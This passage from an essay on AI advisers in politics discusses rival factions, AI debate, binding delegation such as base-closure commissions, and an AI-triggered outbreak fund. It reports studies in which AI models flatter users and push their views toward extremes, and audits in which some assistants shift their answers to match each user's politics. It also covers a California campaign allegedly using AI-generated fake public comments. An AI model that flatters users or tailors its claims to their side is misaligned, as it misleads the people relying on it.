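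This is a strong argument for open persuasion, but a weaker one for secrecy. If an honest warning halved the effect, open conversations would still have saved about 2,300 people in this example. Someone who cares only about the number of lives saved might want to save the other 2,300 too, but would have to weigh them against the people who refused the next vaccine after the secret came out. Secrecy raises another problem for laws such as a carbon price. Governments ask voters to approve such laws partly because voters will have to live with them, and voters who were tricked into saying yes have not really agreed.

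## Rival factions with their own AI advisers

The persuasion experiments mostly gave an AI to only one side. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI could outdo champion debaters, but no second AI argued the other side. In practice, if an environment ministry had a superhuman adviser, the coal companies, the opposition party and foreign governments would soon have one too, and each adviser would work for its own client.

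### When both sides improve

Economists often describe such struggles with a contest model. In the simplest version, a side's chance of winning is its effort divided by the total effort. If an industry spends $9 million to stop a bill and a campaign spends $1 million to pass it, the industry has a 90% chance of winning. If AI makes every dollar on both sides ten times as effective, the industry's chance is still 90%.

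| Who becomes ten times as effective | Industry's effort | Campaign's effort | Industry's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Both sides | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Only the industry | 90 | 1 | 99% |
| Only the campaign | 9 | 10 | 47% |

AI doesn't save equal rivals any money either. If winning is worth $40 million to each of two evenly matched sides, each does best to spend $10 million, because beyond that point another dollar adds less than a dollar to its expected winnings. This doesn't change if AI multiplies both sides' effort by ten. But if one side went without AI and still spent $10 million, its chance of winning would fall from 50% to 9%, so both have to use AI to keep their chances even.

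In a survey of 68 American campaign professionals, split about equally between the parties, 74% said that within an election cycle or two, AI would be essential to compete, according to Campaigns & Elections' *A New Survey Reveals How Campaign Pros Are Actually Using AI*. In the *2026 Member Survey* (2026) from AAPC, the trade association for political consultants, the share using AI for work every day rose from 34% to 57% in a year.

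AI could help most where one side has not organised at all. In the earlier carbon price example, each of the 100 million winners had too little at stake to join a campaign. Free Systems' *Building Political Superintelligence* describes a hypothetical tireless AI delegate for every citizen, which would follow politics and file comments with regulators. If 100 million delegates each gave one cent, they would raise $1 million. Each person would still be slightly better off keeping the cent, but few would bother to stop their delegate from giving it.

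However, organised interests start with a large advantage. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* found that 91 of the 100 organisations that hired the most lobbyists to work on AI policy in 2025 were companies or their trade groups. Canadian lobbyists told Cnockaert (2026), in *AI in lobbying*, that AI saves them time but can't replace strategy or relationships. If they are right, AI can help a small charity with work such as drafting a briefing, but can't give it the access that a large company already has. A minister who receives fifty excellent briefings may rely even more on people they know.

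One natural experiment fits the contest model well. After an online petition site gave its users an AI writing tool, the average score raters gave petitions for persuasiveness rose from 2.46 to 3.12. But the petitions did no better, according to *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025). This could be because everyone's petitions improved together, or because polished writing never mattered much to people deciding whether to sign.

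### Twenty thousand emails

A campaign in California shows what the richer side might do with such tools. In June 2025 Southern California's air regulator voted 7–5 against rules that would have charged fees on new gas heaters and encouraged electric ones. The regulator had estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 early deaths. Before the vote it received more than 20,000 comments opposing them, while most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten.

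A consultant with industry ties had hired CiviClick, which advertises an AI-powered platform for political campaigns, to generate the comments. Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that the regulator's staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders. Only five replied, and three of them knew nothing about the comments. CiviClick's chief executive denies using AI in this campaign. CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026) reports that 22 state and local officials have requested a formal investigation.

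The emails may not have decided the vote. GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* mentions that the consultant's wider campaign also won over almost 40 local governments, and that a federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge the rules in court. Many residents at the meeting worried about the cost.

Public comments often have less influence than their number suggests. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) cites an analysis of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came without any change to the binding text. Regulators can also use AI to keep repetitive comments from overwhelming them. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes that agencies use it to group comments by the issue they raise, so that ten thousand copies of one letter would count as a sign of public concern but as only one piece of evidence.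 Agencies would still have to check that the commenters are real people.

### When opponents bring out the truth

In the contest model, a dollar spent on a false argument counts as much as a dollar spent on a true one. That is too pessimistic if somebody examines the evidence. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Milgrom and Roberts worked out when rival advocates would reveal the truth to a decision-maker.

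Suppose a tribunal must compensate a coal region for the jobs it will lose. The true number is 3,000, and payroll records prove it. Each side can hold back a record but can't forge one. If the tribunal leans toward 5,000, the taxpayers' adviser will produce the records, and if it leans toward 1,000, the region's adviser will. The tribunal ends up with the right number without knowing anything about coal. If the region alone had an adviser, the tribunal would need to be shrewd enough to suspect that missing records meant fewer jobs.

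Milgrom and Roberts found that a well-informed, sophisticated decision-maker may not need competing advocates. A naive decision-maker generally needs more than competition, but competition can be enough if the advocates' interests are sufficiently opposed.

The advocates must also be able to obtain evidence about each other. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) gives the example of two drug companies that can each test only their own drug. If neither publishes a test, each wins 25% of customers. If both publish, each wins 34%, because some customers buy only when they have good evidence. But a company that publishes alone gets 20% while its rival gets 40%, so neither publishes. If each could test the other's drug, both would do so, and customers would learn everything. By the same logic, an island state's adviser can't correct a coal region's figures without access to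 the region's records.

Gentzkow and Kamenica also assume that nobody can drown out a rival with useless messages, but regulators now fear this kind of flooding. Their survey of earlier work includes a result by Dewatripont and Tirole that favours two opposed advocates over one neutral investigator. Evidence takes effort to find, and an advocate paid for winning has more reason to look for it. AI may weaken this argument by making evidence easier to find.

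A permit hearing or a trade tribunal can meet these conditions, since it has records to check and officials whose job is to read them. Elections meet them less well, because a single vote rarely changes the result, so voters have little reason to study the evidence. The UN climate talks have no judge, and the governments that hear the arguments are also the parties to the dispute.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues tested whether debate between AIs helps people who already have strong opinions. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on Covid-19 and half sceptical, to judge whether claims about the disease were true. In some sessions, two copies of an AI model argued opposite sides for three rounds. In others, a single AI argued for a randomly chosen side, so it was wrong about half the time.

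Debate raised the share of correct judgements from 63% to 70%, while the single adviser left it roughly unchanged, at 60%. Debate helped sceptics about as much as the others, raising their share from 62% to 69%. But sceptics also improved with the single adviser, and for them the difference between the two methods could be due to chance. The experiment came close to the conditions in the theory, because scientific papers could settle the claims and the participants had agreed to spend about eleven minutes on each.

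### Clever reasoning and flattering advisers

Better reasoning might make factions more divided if people use it to defend what their side already believes. In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) gave 1,111 American adults a table of results to interpret. In one version, 223 patients who used a skin cream got better and 75 got worse, while 107 of those who didn't use it got better and 21 got worse. The improvement rate was lower with the cream (75%) than without it (84%), but the cream looks successful to anyone who doesn't compare the proportions. Other participants saw the same numbers presented as the effect of a gun ban on crime.

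People who were good with numbers did much better on the skin cream question. On the gun ban question, they did better mainly when the correct answer suited their politics, so the most numerate people were also the most polarised. Kahan and colleagues argue that this bias is rational for each person, because a voter can lose friends by disagreeing with them about climate change, while one voter's mistake about it has no effect on the climate.

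This result has not held up well. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, repeated the experiment with 2,355 Americans and five political topics. Numerate people did better by the same amount whether or not the correct answer suited their side. Of the ten earlier independent attempts the paper lists, one reproduced the original finding, six failed and three had mixed results.

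People of all abilities were 9.3 percentage points more likely to get the answer right when it suited their politics. So the best evidence suggests that greater skill makes both sides more accurate but doesn't close the gap between them. An AI adviser could do the calculation for everyone, but a client who disliked the answer could ask it for reasons to doubt the study.

Advisers might also flatter their clients. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading AI models endorsed what users had done 49% more often than other people did. In experiments with 2,405 people, even one conversation with a flattering AI made participants less willing to take responsibility for a quarrel and repair it. A negotiator with such an adviser might be slower to compromise. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*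 found that flattering chatbots also made people's political views more extreme.

Ordinary AI models seem to do less harm. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) asked 1,500 people which way they were leaning on decisions such as how to invest or how much money to share, then let some of them consult an AI. The AI offered 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. Even so, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% expected the AI to push people apart.

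The likely reason is that even a flattering AI mentioned facts that people had overlooked. When Conlon and Schwardmann told the AI to flatter more, the gap between the two groups was about as wide as without any AI. But few of these decisions involved party loyalty, and nobody had designed the AI to serve a faction. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), researchers gave chatbots a partisan slant, and even people from the opposing party moved towards the chatbot's position. Factions therefore have a reason to want undecided people to consult their AI rather than a rival's.

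### A coal region and an island state

Suppose a coal region and a low-lying island state have equally good advisers and are negotiating over closing the region's power stations ten years early. The island state leads a group of countries willing to pay up to $4 billion for the early closure. The region's adviser estimates that closure would cost $5 billion, and the island's adviser estimates $1 billion. Then both sides open their records on wages, power contracts and repairs, and the advisers agree that it would cost $3 billion.

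Because of this agreement, a deal that looked impossible at $5 billion would now leave both sides better off. But any payment between $3 billion and $4 billion would do that, and the records can't show who should get the $1 billion difference. The region's adviser will say that its miners powered the country for a century. The island's adviser will say that its people caused almost none of the warming. Both statements are true and neither refutes the other, so cleverer advisers would only argue each case more eloquently. Bargaining agents might settle on a figure quickly, but it would depend on which side could more easily walk away.

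Some disputes that look factual also involve a choice of values. Suppose both advisers predict that rising seas will do $100 billion of damage 75 years from now. If harm counts for 1% less for each year of delay, that damage is worth about $47 billion today. At 5% a year, it is worth only $2.6 billion. Economists can observe interest rates, but those don't determine how much a government should care about people not yet born. Both advisers will have good arguments, the region's for 5% and the island's for 1%.

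Free Systems, which is otherwise very hopeful about AI in politics, concedes that no amount of intelligence can undo such conflicts. People sometimes change their values after hearing a good argument, but an adviser employed by the coal region has little reason to look for arguments that would persuade the region to give way.

### An adviser that both sides trust

The two sides could share an adviser instead, and Rahman and colleagues' results suggest this could be valuable. When the single AI happened to argue for the truth, people's final judgements were right about 84% of the time, compared with 70% after a debate. When it argued for a falsehood, they were right only 37% of the time. At those rates, a single adviser has to be right in about 70% of cases to do as well as two opposing ones. An honest superhuman adviser could easily be that accurate, but each side would need some way of knowing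 that it was honest.

In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Goldhaber hopes that advisers with shared, reliable methods would lead everyone to similar conclusions about a common danger, and that people would act on those conclusions because they knew others had heard them too. He warns that trust in the advisers would vanish as soon as somebody decided in advance what they should conclude. Many developers will also claim that their AI is truthful, and it may be hard to tell which claims are justified.

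Testing for neutrality is hard because an AI can treat clients differently without any of them noticing. For *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) held 7,500 conversations with six AI systems, each time playing a user with a randomly chosen political identity. On climate change, five of the six gave the same firm answer to everyone. On abortion, GPT-5.5 shifted towards the user's view, while Google's Gemma refused to take a position with anyone. Grok 4.3 accommodated conservatives but not liberals.

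An average score would miss these differences, because a system that refuses everyone, one that always gives a balanced answer and one that tells each side what it wants to hear could all score 5 out of 10. An update can also remove a system's neutrality. An earlier version of Grok had accommodated liberals on abortion too, and the change barely moved its average position.

Rivals who shared an adviser would therefore have to test it while posing as each other, and then stop the developer from altering it. They would also have to agree on the questions. Free Systems describes an experiment in which small changes to the wording of shareholder proposals easily reversed an AI's advice on how to vote.

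Rival factions may also fight over who runs the audit. In 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy on the suppression of accuracy in AI systems. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth" (Noble and Tsukayama, 2026, *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*). Rival states don't even have a common government that could run the audit.

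Governments already share one scientific adviser on climate change, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and approve the summaries of its main reports line by line. Saudi Arabia and Tuvalu have equal chances to object, so neither can easily call the result biased. But in 2018 the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the UN climate talks "welcome" the panel's report on 1.5°C of warming, although governments had approved its summary two months earlier.

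A shared AI could answer objections faster than the panel's scientists can, and show every government the reasoning behind each number. It could calculate the damage at both the 1% and 5% rates, but it could not choose between them without taking a side, so the coal region and the island state would still have to argue about which to use.

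## Giving expert or AI advice binding force

If politicians tend to ignore good advice, they could agree beforehand to follow it. An AI whose recommendations took effect automatically would have authority, like the housing inspector in the boiler example, and would no longer be an adviser. Legislatures have given human experts this kind of authority for decades, and the US Congress did so to close military bases.

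### Closing military bases

A 1977 law required the Pentagon to complete long studies before closing a large base, and opponents could challenge the studies in court. No major base closed in the 1980s, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Military Base Closures*. Members of Congress could agree that the country had too many bases and still defend the one that employed their own constituents.

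In 1988 Congress handed the problem to an independent commission. In the later rounds, the Secretary of Defense drew up a list of closures, using uniform criteria and data checked by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The commission held public hearings and could change the list, which the president then had to accept or reject as a whole. If the president accepted it, Congress had 45 days to reject the entire list but could not remove individual bases. If Congress did nothing, the Pentagon had to start the closures within two years and finish within about six.

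A simplified example shows why these rules work. Suppose 20 members of a 100-seat legislature each have an unneeded base in their district. Closing a base costs its district 60 and saves every district 1, so closing all 20 would bring a net gain of 800.

Under ordinary rules, a member whose base was on the list would lose 59 if it closed. To remove it from the list, she needs the votes of 50 colleagues. Each gives up only 1 by helping her, so she can win them over with favours worth slightly more than 50 in total. All 20 members with bases on the list do the same, and no base closes.

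Under the commission's rules, the 20 members can save their bases only by defeating the whole list. If it takes effect, they lose 40 each, or 800 together. The president has already accepted the list and would probably veto a rejection, so they need a two-thirds majority. They would have to win over 47 colleagues who each gain 20 from the list. That would take favours worth 940, more than the 800 they stand to lose, so the bases close. If a simple majority were enough, they would need only 31 colleagues, and could save their bases with favours worth 620. The ban on amendments therefore works best together with the president's veto.

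Congress never rejected a base-closure list, and in 2005 the House voted 324 to 85 against rejecting one. The five rounds, in 1988, 1991, 1993, 1995 and 2005, selected 424 bases or parts of bases for closure or reorganisation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Excess Military Infrastructure and the Base Realignment and Closure (BRAC) Process* (2025). The rounds cut the Pentagon's infrastructure by an average of about 5% each, measured by replacement cost.

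The savings are less certain. By 2020 the rounds had cost $64.5 billion, about 50% more than the commissions had estimated. The Pentagon says they save $12 billion a year, but GAO doubted in 2022 that this figure was still accurate, and the Pentagon lacked complete records to support it.

The Pentagon asked for another round of base closures in each of its budgets for 2013 to 2018, and Congress refused every time. One reason was that the cost of the 2005 round had risen from $21 billion to $35 billion. Members also had less reason to agree that the armed forces needed fewer bases. The first four rounds took place as the forces shrank after the Cold War, but by 2005 the forces were stable or growing. In 2017 the Pentagon said that 22% of its infrastructure was unnecessary, but GAO found the analysis too inaccurate to rely on. A trusted AI could have produced a better estimate, though that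 estimate might have weakened the Pentagon's case, since later Pentagon reports described spare space in some places and shortages in others.

### Carbon budgets and interest rates

Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 gives experts less power. It created the Climate Change Committee, which recommends a carbon budget, or limit on the country's emissions, for each five-year period. ECIU's *Analysis* explains that ministers may set the budget higher or lower than the committee recommends, and that both Houses of Parliament must approve it. Once approved, the budget is legally binding. The High Court ruled in 2022 and 2024 that the government's plans for meeting its budgets were unlawful, and ministers had to rewrite them.

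The system has worked so far. In June 2026 the energy secretary, Miliband (2026), proposed a seventh carbon budget that would cut emissions to about 87% below their 1990 level in 2038–42, exactly as the committee had recommended. The Commons approved it by 329 votes to 93, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Draft Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026). The Lords voted 61 to 60 for a motion regretting it, but the motion had no legal effect.

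But the parties no longer agree on the Climate Change Act, which MPs passed in 2008 by 463 votes to 3. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal it if her party won the next election. *Badenoch makes false claims in attack on Climate Change Act* (Ward, 2025) disputes her reasons. In Parliament, a Conservative spokesman, Andrew Bowie, defended the promise after a Labour MP read out praise for the Act from Bowie's own website (Hansard). In October 2026 environmental groups warned that government decisions on oil drilling, Heathrow airport, electric cars and heat pumps could together breach the carbon budgets (BusinessGreen, *'Climate climbdown'*, 2026).

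Independent central banks have more power, because their interest rate decisions take effect without a legislative vote. Politicians gave them this power partly to keep themselves from cutting rates before an election and leaving the inflation for later. The seven governors of the US Federal Reserve serve staggered 14-year terms, and a president can remove them only "for cause", as Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Blocks President From Firing Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook* (2026) explains.

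President Trump tried to dismiss one of them, Lisa Cook, in August 2025, alleging mortgage fraud, which she denies. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that she could stay for now because he had not given her a proper chance to respond. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) reports that the court let presidents dismiss the heads of other independent agencies at will on the same day. In October Trump set up a committee to investigate Cook and called her to a White House hearing, according to *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook* (PBS News, 2026). Her lawyer said she had no duty to attend. *Trump sics ‘committee of inquiry’ on Lisa Cook* (Raw Story, 2026) reports that both sides asked a judge in early November to pause their court case.

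| Arrangement | If politicians do nothing | How politicians can escape it | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US base closures | The listed bases close | Reject the whole list, or refuse to authorise a round | No round since 2005 |
| UK carbon budgets | The new budget does not take effect | Vote the budget down, or repeal the Act | Seventh budget approved, but the Conservatives promise repeal |
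| US interest rates | The Federal Reserve's decision stands | Change the law, or replace the governors | The president is still trying to remove a governor |

The June rulings would affect any American agency set up to prevent catastrophes. If Congress let a pandemic board spend money on its own judgement, a president could probably dismiss its members for doing so.

### When politicians will bind themselves

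Politicians accepted these arrangements when they broadly agreed on the goal, such as fewer bases, lower emissions or stable prices, and did not know exactly who would lose. A carbon budget, for example, limits a country's total emissions many years ahead without specifying whose emissions must fall. The arrangements also let politicians blame somebody else. A member of Congress could defend the local base at the hearings, vote against the list and tell voters that the commission had overruled her.

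Pandemic preparedness meets these conditions fairly well, because almost nobody wants a pandemic and nobody knows where the next one will start. A plan to phase out fossil fuels meets them poorly, because coal regions and oil exporters already know they would lose from it.

AI could also make it harder to set up such a commission. In the example, before anyone knows which bases are on the list, each member has a one in five chance of losing a base and expects to gain 8 (20 − 0.2 × 60), so all 100 would vote to create the commission. If an AI correctly predicted the list beforehand, 20 members would know they stood to lose 40 each. They could offer 31 colleagues favours worth a little over 620 in total to defeat the bill. Forecasts pose the same danger to other reforms.

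Existing veto players also have to agree to any such arrangement, and a later legislature can repeal it. In 2010 Congress created a board to restrain spending on Medicare, the health programme for older Americans. If official forecasters predicted that spending would grow faster than a set rate, the board's cuts would take effect unless Congress passed equivalent savings. Nobody ever served on the board, and Congress abolished it in 2018 before a forecast had triggered any cuts.

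### An AI as author or arbitrator

An AI could take over the commission's job and write a package that legislators would have to accept or reject as a whole. It could compare millions of combinations and choose the one that would do the most good while still being likely to pass.

This would give a lot of power to whoever set the AI's goals. The economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal showed in 1978 how much someone who makes a take-it-or-leave-it proposal can gain. Suppose the legislator with the deciding vote, like the party at 2 in the earlier veto example, will accept anything between 0 and 4 over a status quo of 0. The proposer can choose 1 or 3.9, and either will pass. If legislators could amend the proposal, they would probably move it to 2.

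States could also sign a treaty naming an AI as the arbitrator of their disputes. It could rule within hours, and a country could not paralyse it by refusing to appoint judges, as the United States did to the World Trade Organization's appeals body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019. But the AI would need updates, computers and data, which a country could refuse to approve or supply. It also could not enforce its rulings. When an international tribunal rejected most of China's claims in the South China Sea in 2016, China ignored the decision.

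### An outbreak fund that pays automatically

A rule that releases money when a forecast passes a set level looks more practical. The World Bank tried something similar without AI in 2017, when it set up a fund to pay poor countries once an outbreak met fixed conditions. The fund's insurance paid nothing for an Ebola epidemic that killed more than 2,000 people in the Democratic Republic of Congo, because too few people had died in a second country. It paid about $196 million for Covid-19, but only in April 2020, after the virus had spread around the world. A fund that relied on a good forecast could pay before so many people died.

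Suppose a legislature puts $10 billion into such a fund, and spending it early would prevent $100 billion of damage in a severe epidemic. Releasing the money is worthwhile if the chance of a severe epidemic without the spending is above 10%. The legislature orders the fund to pay when an AI's forecast reaches 10%, unless a majority votes within a week to stop the payment. Legislators who would never have voted for the money in a quiet year can then stop it only by voting publicly, during an outbreak, against a forecast that everyone can read.

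Even a perfectly accurate forecaster would cause political trouble. When it forecasts a 10% chance of a severe epidemic, none would follow in nine cases out of ten, even without the money. The chance that the first three such releases would all be unnecessary is 73% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). A release that did stop an epidemic would look unnecessary too. The legislature might well abolish the fund before it had visibly saved anyone. Legislators could reduce this risk by paying for tests and monitoring at a low threshold and vaccine production only at 20%, but the vaccines would then come later.

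Whoever controls the forecast would in effect control the $10 billion. A vaccine manufacturer would profit if the forecast rose from 9% to 11%, a finance minister might want it to fall, and a government worried about tourism might hide cases. Even a software update made in good faith could release the money without any change in the virus.

The fund could use three forecasts from separate organisations and act on the middle one. If two were 7% and 8% and a manufacturer had pushed the third up to 40%, the middle figure would be 8%, whereas the average would be about 18% and would trigger the fund. But three AIs that relied on the same data could all make the same mistake. An independent body would have to choose the forecasters and approve their updates, and politicians could try to replace its members, as Trump has tried to replace Cook.

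### Whether people would accept it

Reports that people trust AI more than politicians usually come from Global Dialogues, a series of online surveys. The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* says that 58% of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives, and that 37% think AI could make better decisions on their behalf. However, Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* gives 58% as the share who trust their chatbot at all, compared with 28% who trust elected officials. The 58% figure may therefore not show that most people trust AI more than politicians. The 37% who think AI could make better decisions do not necessarily want it to make them.

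The Collective Intelligence Project asked about that more directly in a later round. Only 3.7% of participants most wanted an AI to make community decisions for them, while 49.7% preferred an AI that helped them understand the issues and left the decision to them. And 65.8% said AI should never set the rules everyone lives under, even if it decided more accurately than humans. But just 8.4% wanted another human to decide for them, which means much of the objection is to giving up the decision at all. The 1,103 participants came from 69 countries, but two-thirds were under 35 and all had joined online, which probably makes them friendlier to AI than the general public.

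Larger surveys are less favourable to AI. More than half of 48,000 people in 47 countries were unwilling to trust it, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) reports that 35% of people in its member countries were not confident that government use of AI would bring any of six benefits, such as lower costs or fair treatment. None of these surveys covered a fund whose rules an elected legislature had written. People might accept such a fund more readily, much as they accept central banks.

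### The case against

Delegation appeals to politicians because it lets them shift blame, but that also makes it harder to hold anyone responsible. A member of Congress can blame a commission for closing a military base, and voters can't remove the commission. Delegating to an AI would make this worse, because nobody can punish an AI, and the legislature, the developer and the agency running it could all blame each other.

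Experts with binding power also make mistakes. The 2005 commission found that the Pentagon had "vastly overestimated" the savings from its own list. The commission could correct the list because it was independent and able to question the generals. If the AI were better than every human expert, officials might have trouble spotting its errors, and a rule against amendments would force legislators to accept a mistake along with everything else in the package.

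The people who run the system may also abuse it. In September 2025 Albania appointed an AI called Diella as a minister and promised it would keep corruption out of public contracts. A few months later, prosecutors accused the heads of the state agency that developed Diella of rigging tenders.

Even if an AI were perfectly accurate and honest, people could still object that giving its advice binding force undermines self-government. In the later Global Dialogues round, at least 45% of every demographic group agreed that humans should decide because humans have to live with the results. This objection is strong against an AI that chooses a country's goals or writes its laws. It is much weaker against an outbreak fund, where elected legislators have already decided what to buy and how much risk to accept, and the AI only estimates whether the danger has reached that level.

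Legislators could protect self-government by making the arrangement easy to cancel, but it would then bind them less. With an outbreak fund, they could keep most of both self-government and binding force by reserving the right to stop each payment by majority vote. But an oil-producing country that had promised to close its wells on an AI's order would use the same right to block the order as soon as it came.

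## From adopted policy to working protection

An outbreak fund could pay out on time and still protect nobody if officials failed to turn its $10 billion into tests, vaccines and trained nurses. They would often have to do this through agencies that had no part in setting up the fund. Countries that sign a treaty also still have to carry it out. At the end of May's World Health Assembly, WHO's director-general told delegates that "the real work resumes" when they return home (WHO, 2026).

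### Seventy approvals in Oakland

In 1966 the Economic Development Administration, a US federal agency, promised Oakland, California, about $23 million for public works to create jobs for the city's minority residents. One project was an aircraft hangar that the city would lease to an airline, which would hire local people. The money was available and hardly anybody objected, yet after several years almost nothing had happened, according to *The EDA in Oakland*.

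The political scientists Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky studied the failure in *Implementation* (1973) and found causes "of a prosaic and everyday character". They counted 70 separate agreements that the programme needed from federal officials, the port, the airline and others. If each agreement independently had a 99% chance of going through, the chance of getting all 70 was about 49%, and if each had a 95% chance, it was under 3%.

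Governments carry out many programmes despite these seemingly very low odds of success. One reason is that people who are refused an approval usually try again. Approvals are also linked, because one meeting can settle several, and officials who see a project moving forward tend to go along with it. The table shows how much difference these factors make.

| Chance of each approval | All 70, one try each | All 70, with a second try after any refusal | Ten packages of seven, one try each |
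|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 49% | 99% | 90% |
| 95% | 3% | 84% | 60% |
| 90% | 0.06% | 49% | 35% |

Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, objected that nobody had evidence for the probabilities and that the model fits only one special case. The arithmetic still shows how small improvements compound. An AI that raised the chance of each approval from 95% to 99%, by catching errors in the paperwork and reminding people of deadlines, would raise the overall chance of success from 3% to 49%.

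However, the table gives the second try the same chance of success as the first. That is reasonable if the first application was missing a page, but an official who refused because the project would hurt their department will probably refuse again. Retrying also takes time. Even if nobody refuses, 70 approvals in a row at two weeks each take almost three years.

AI might help more before a policy is adopted, by finding a design that needs fewer approvals. Pressman and Wildavsky criticised the agency for subsidising buildings in the hope that employers would later hire people, instead of subsidising wages directly. A good adviser could have suggested the wage subsidy in 1966.

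### A health duty that most countries missed

The International Health Regulations are legally binding rules on stopping the spread of disease, and 196 states have accepted them. The current version, from 2005, requires every country to have core capacities, such as laboratories, disease surveillance and trained staff at airports, to detect, report and respond to outbreaks.

By the June 2012 deadline, only 42 of 193 countries said they had met the requirements, according to WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2015), and 118 received a two-year extension. By November 2014, with Ebola spreading in West Africa, the number had risen only to 64. Another 81 countries had asked for more time, and 48 had not told WHO what they intended to do.

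The committee that reviewed these requests found some of the causes Pressman and Wildavsky would have expected. The national offices responsible for the regulations often lacked the authority to act. Other ministries thought the regulations were solely the health ministry's job. Trained staff kept leaving, money was short, and some countries were at war. The committee also complained that governments were concentrating on extending the deadline instead of expanding their capacities. AI could make up for some of the missing expertise, but it could not make an agriculture ministry cooperate with health officials. To address the lack of authority, amendments that took effect in September 2025 require each country to designate a national authority for the regulations.

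Countries have become good at reporting on their preparedness for health emergencies. WHO's *Health Emergency Preparedness* (2026) reports that 195 countries submitted a self-assessment in 2025. In WHO's *SPAR* (2024), a set of country records, the average score for 2024 was 64 out of 100. Switzerland gave itself 90, Syria 41 and Suriname 40.

Governments have an incentive to overrate their own preparedness. *Estimating global public health security preparedness capacity* (Bishowkarma, Bell and colleagues, 2026) compared 108 self-assessments with evaluations that outside experts helped carry out in the same country and year. The self-assessed scores were 13 points higher on average. The gap shrank from 20 points in 2016–17 to 6 in 2022–23, partly because the WHO revised both questionnaires to match better. If the 2024 average is still about 6 points too high, the true figure is nearer 58.

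Capacity can also decline after a country builds it. Average scores in the WHO's Western Pacific region rose from 68% in 2021 to 72% in 2022, then fell to 66% in 2023, according to *Progress on International Health Regulations (2005) core capacities in WHO's Western Pacific* (2025).

A completed self-assessment is weak evidence that a country will act. For 2023, 194 countries submitted theirs, the highest share since 2010, but WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) notes that countries were still slow to notify WHO of outbreaks and to confirm reports from other sources. An AI could fill in the annual questionnaire in minutes, which would free a few overworked officials for other tasks but might also make a weak system look stronger than it is.

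### How the rankings fared against Covid-19

In October 2019, the Global Health Security Index, which outside experts compile, ranked the United States first and Britain second for epidemic preparedness. Within 18 months, both had suffered some of the highest Covid-19 death tolls in the rich world.

Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, tested whether this was part of a wider pattern. They used estimates of infections and deaths in 177 countries from January 2020 to September 2021, corrected for under-reporting. They adjusted infection rates for conditions such as altitude, season and income, and death rates among the infected for age and other health risks. Then they checked whether the remaining differences between countries were related to any of 28 measures of preparedness, health care, government and society.

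Neither the preparedness scores nor the measures of government effectiveness had a meaningful association with infections or with the death rate among the infected. Countries where people trusted the government, and especially those where people trusted each other, had fewer infections, though not a lower death rate among the infected. If the relationship were causal, raising every country to at least Denmark's level of trust in government would have cut infections worldwide by 12.9%, and doing the same for trust in other people by 40.3%. Among richer countries, those with more trust also vaccinated more people.

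Bollyky and colleagues warn that they did not design the study to identify causes. They tested each measure on its own, and countries where people distrust each other also tend to have more inequality and corruption, either of which could be the real cause. The infection figures are estimates, some of them very rough. The figure for Afghanistan implies nearly one infection per inhabitant, with a range from about half that to slightly more than one. But Casey (2023), in *Covid-19*, also found that both kinds of trust were associated with fewer deaths in a group of mainly advanced countries.

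Other studies have been more favorable to the preparedness scores. Well-prepared countries test more people, so they record more of their cases and can look worse than they are. After correcting for this, *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* found that a 10% higher GHS score went with a 13.5% lower infection rate 100 days after a country's first reported case. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that among major EU countries and Britain, those with higher scores had more deaths per person early in the pandemic but fewer by July 2021.

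*Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) may explain part of the disagreement. Across 59 countries, higher index scores went with fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. But the relationship was weaker among rich countries alone and among emerging economies alone, so the scores seem partly to measure how rich and stable a country is. The study also used the 2021 edition of the index, which came out well into the pandemic, so the scores could reflect events they were supposed to predict.

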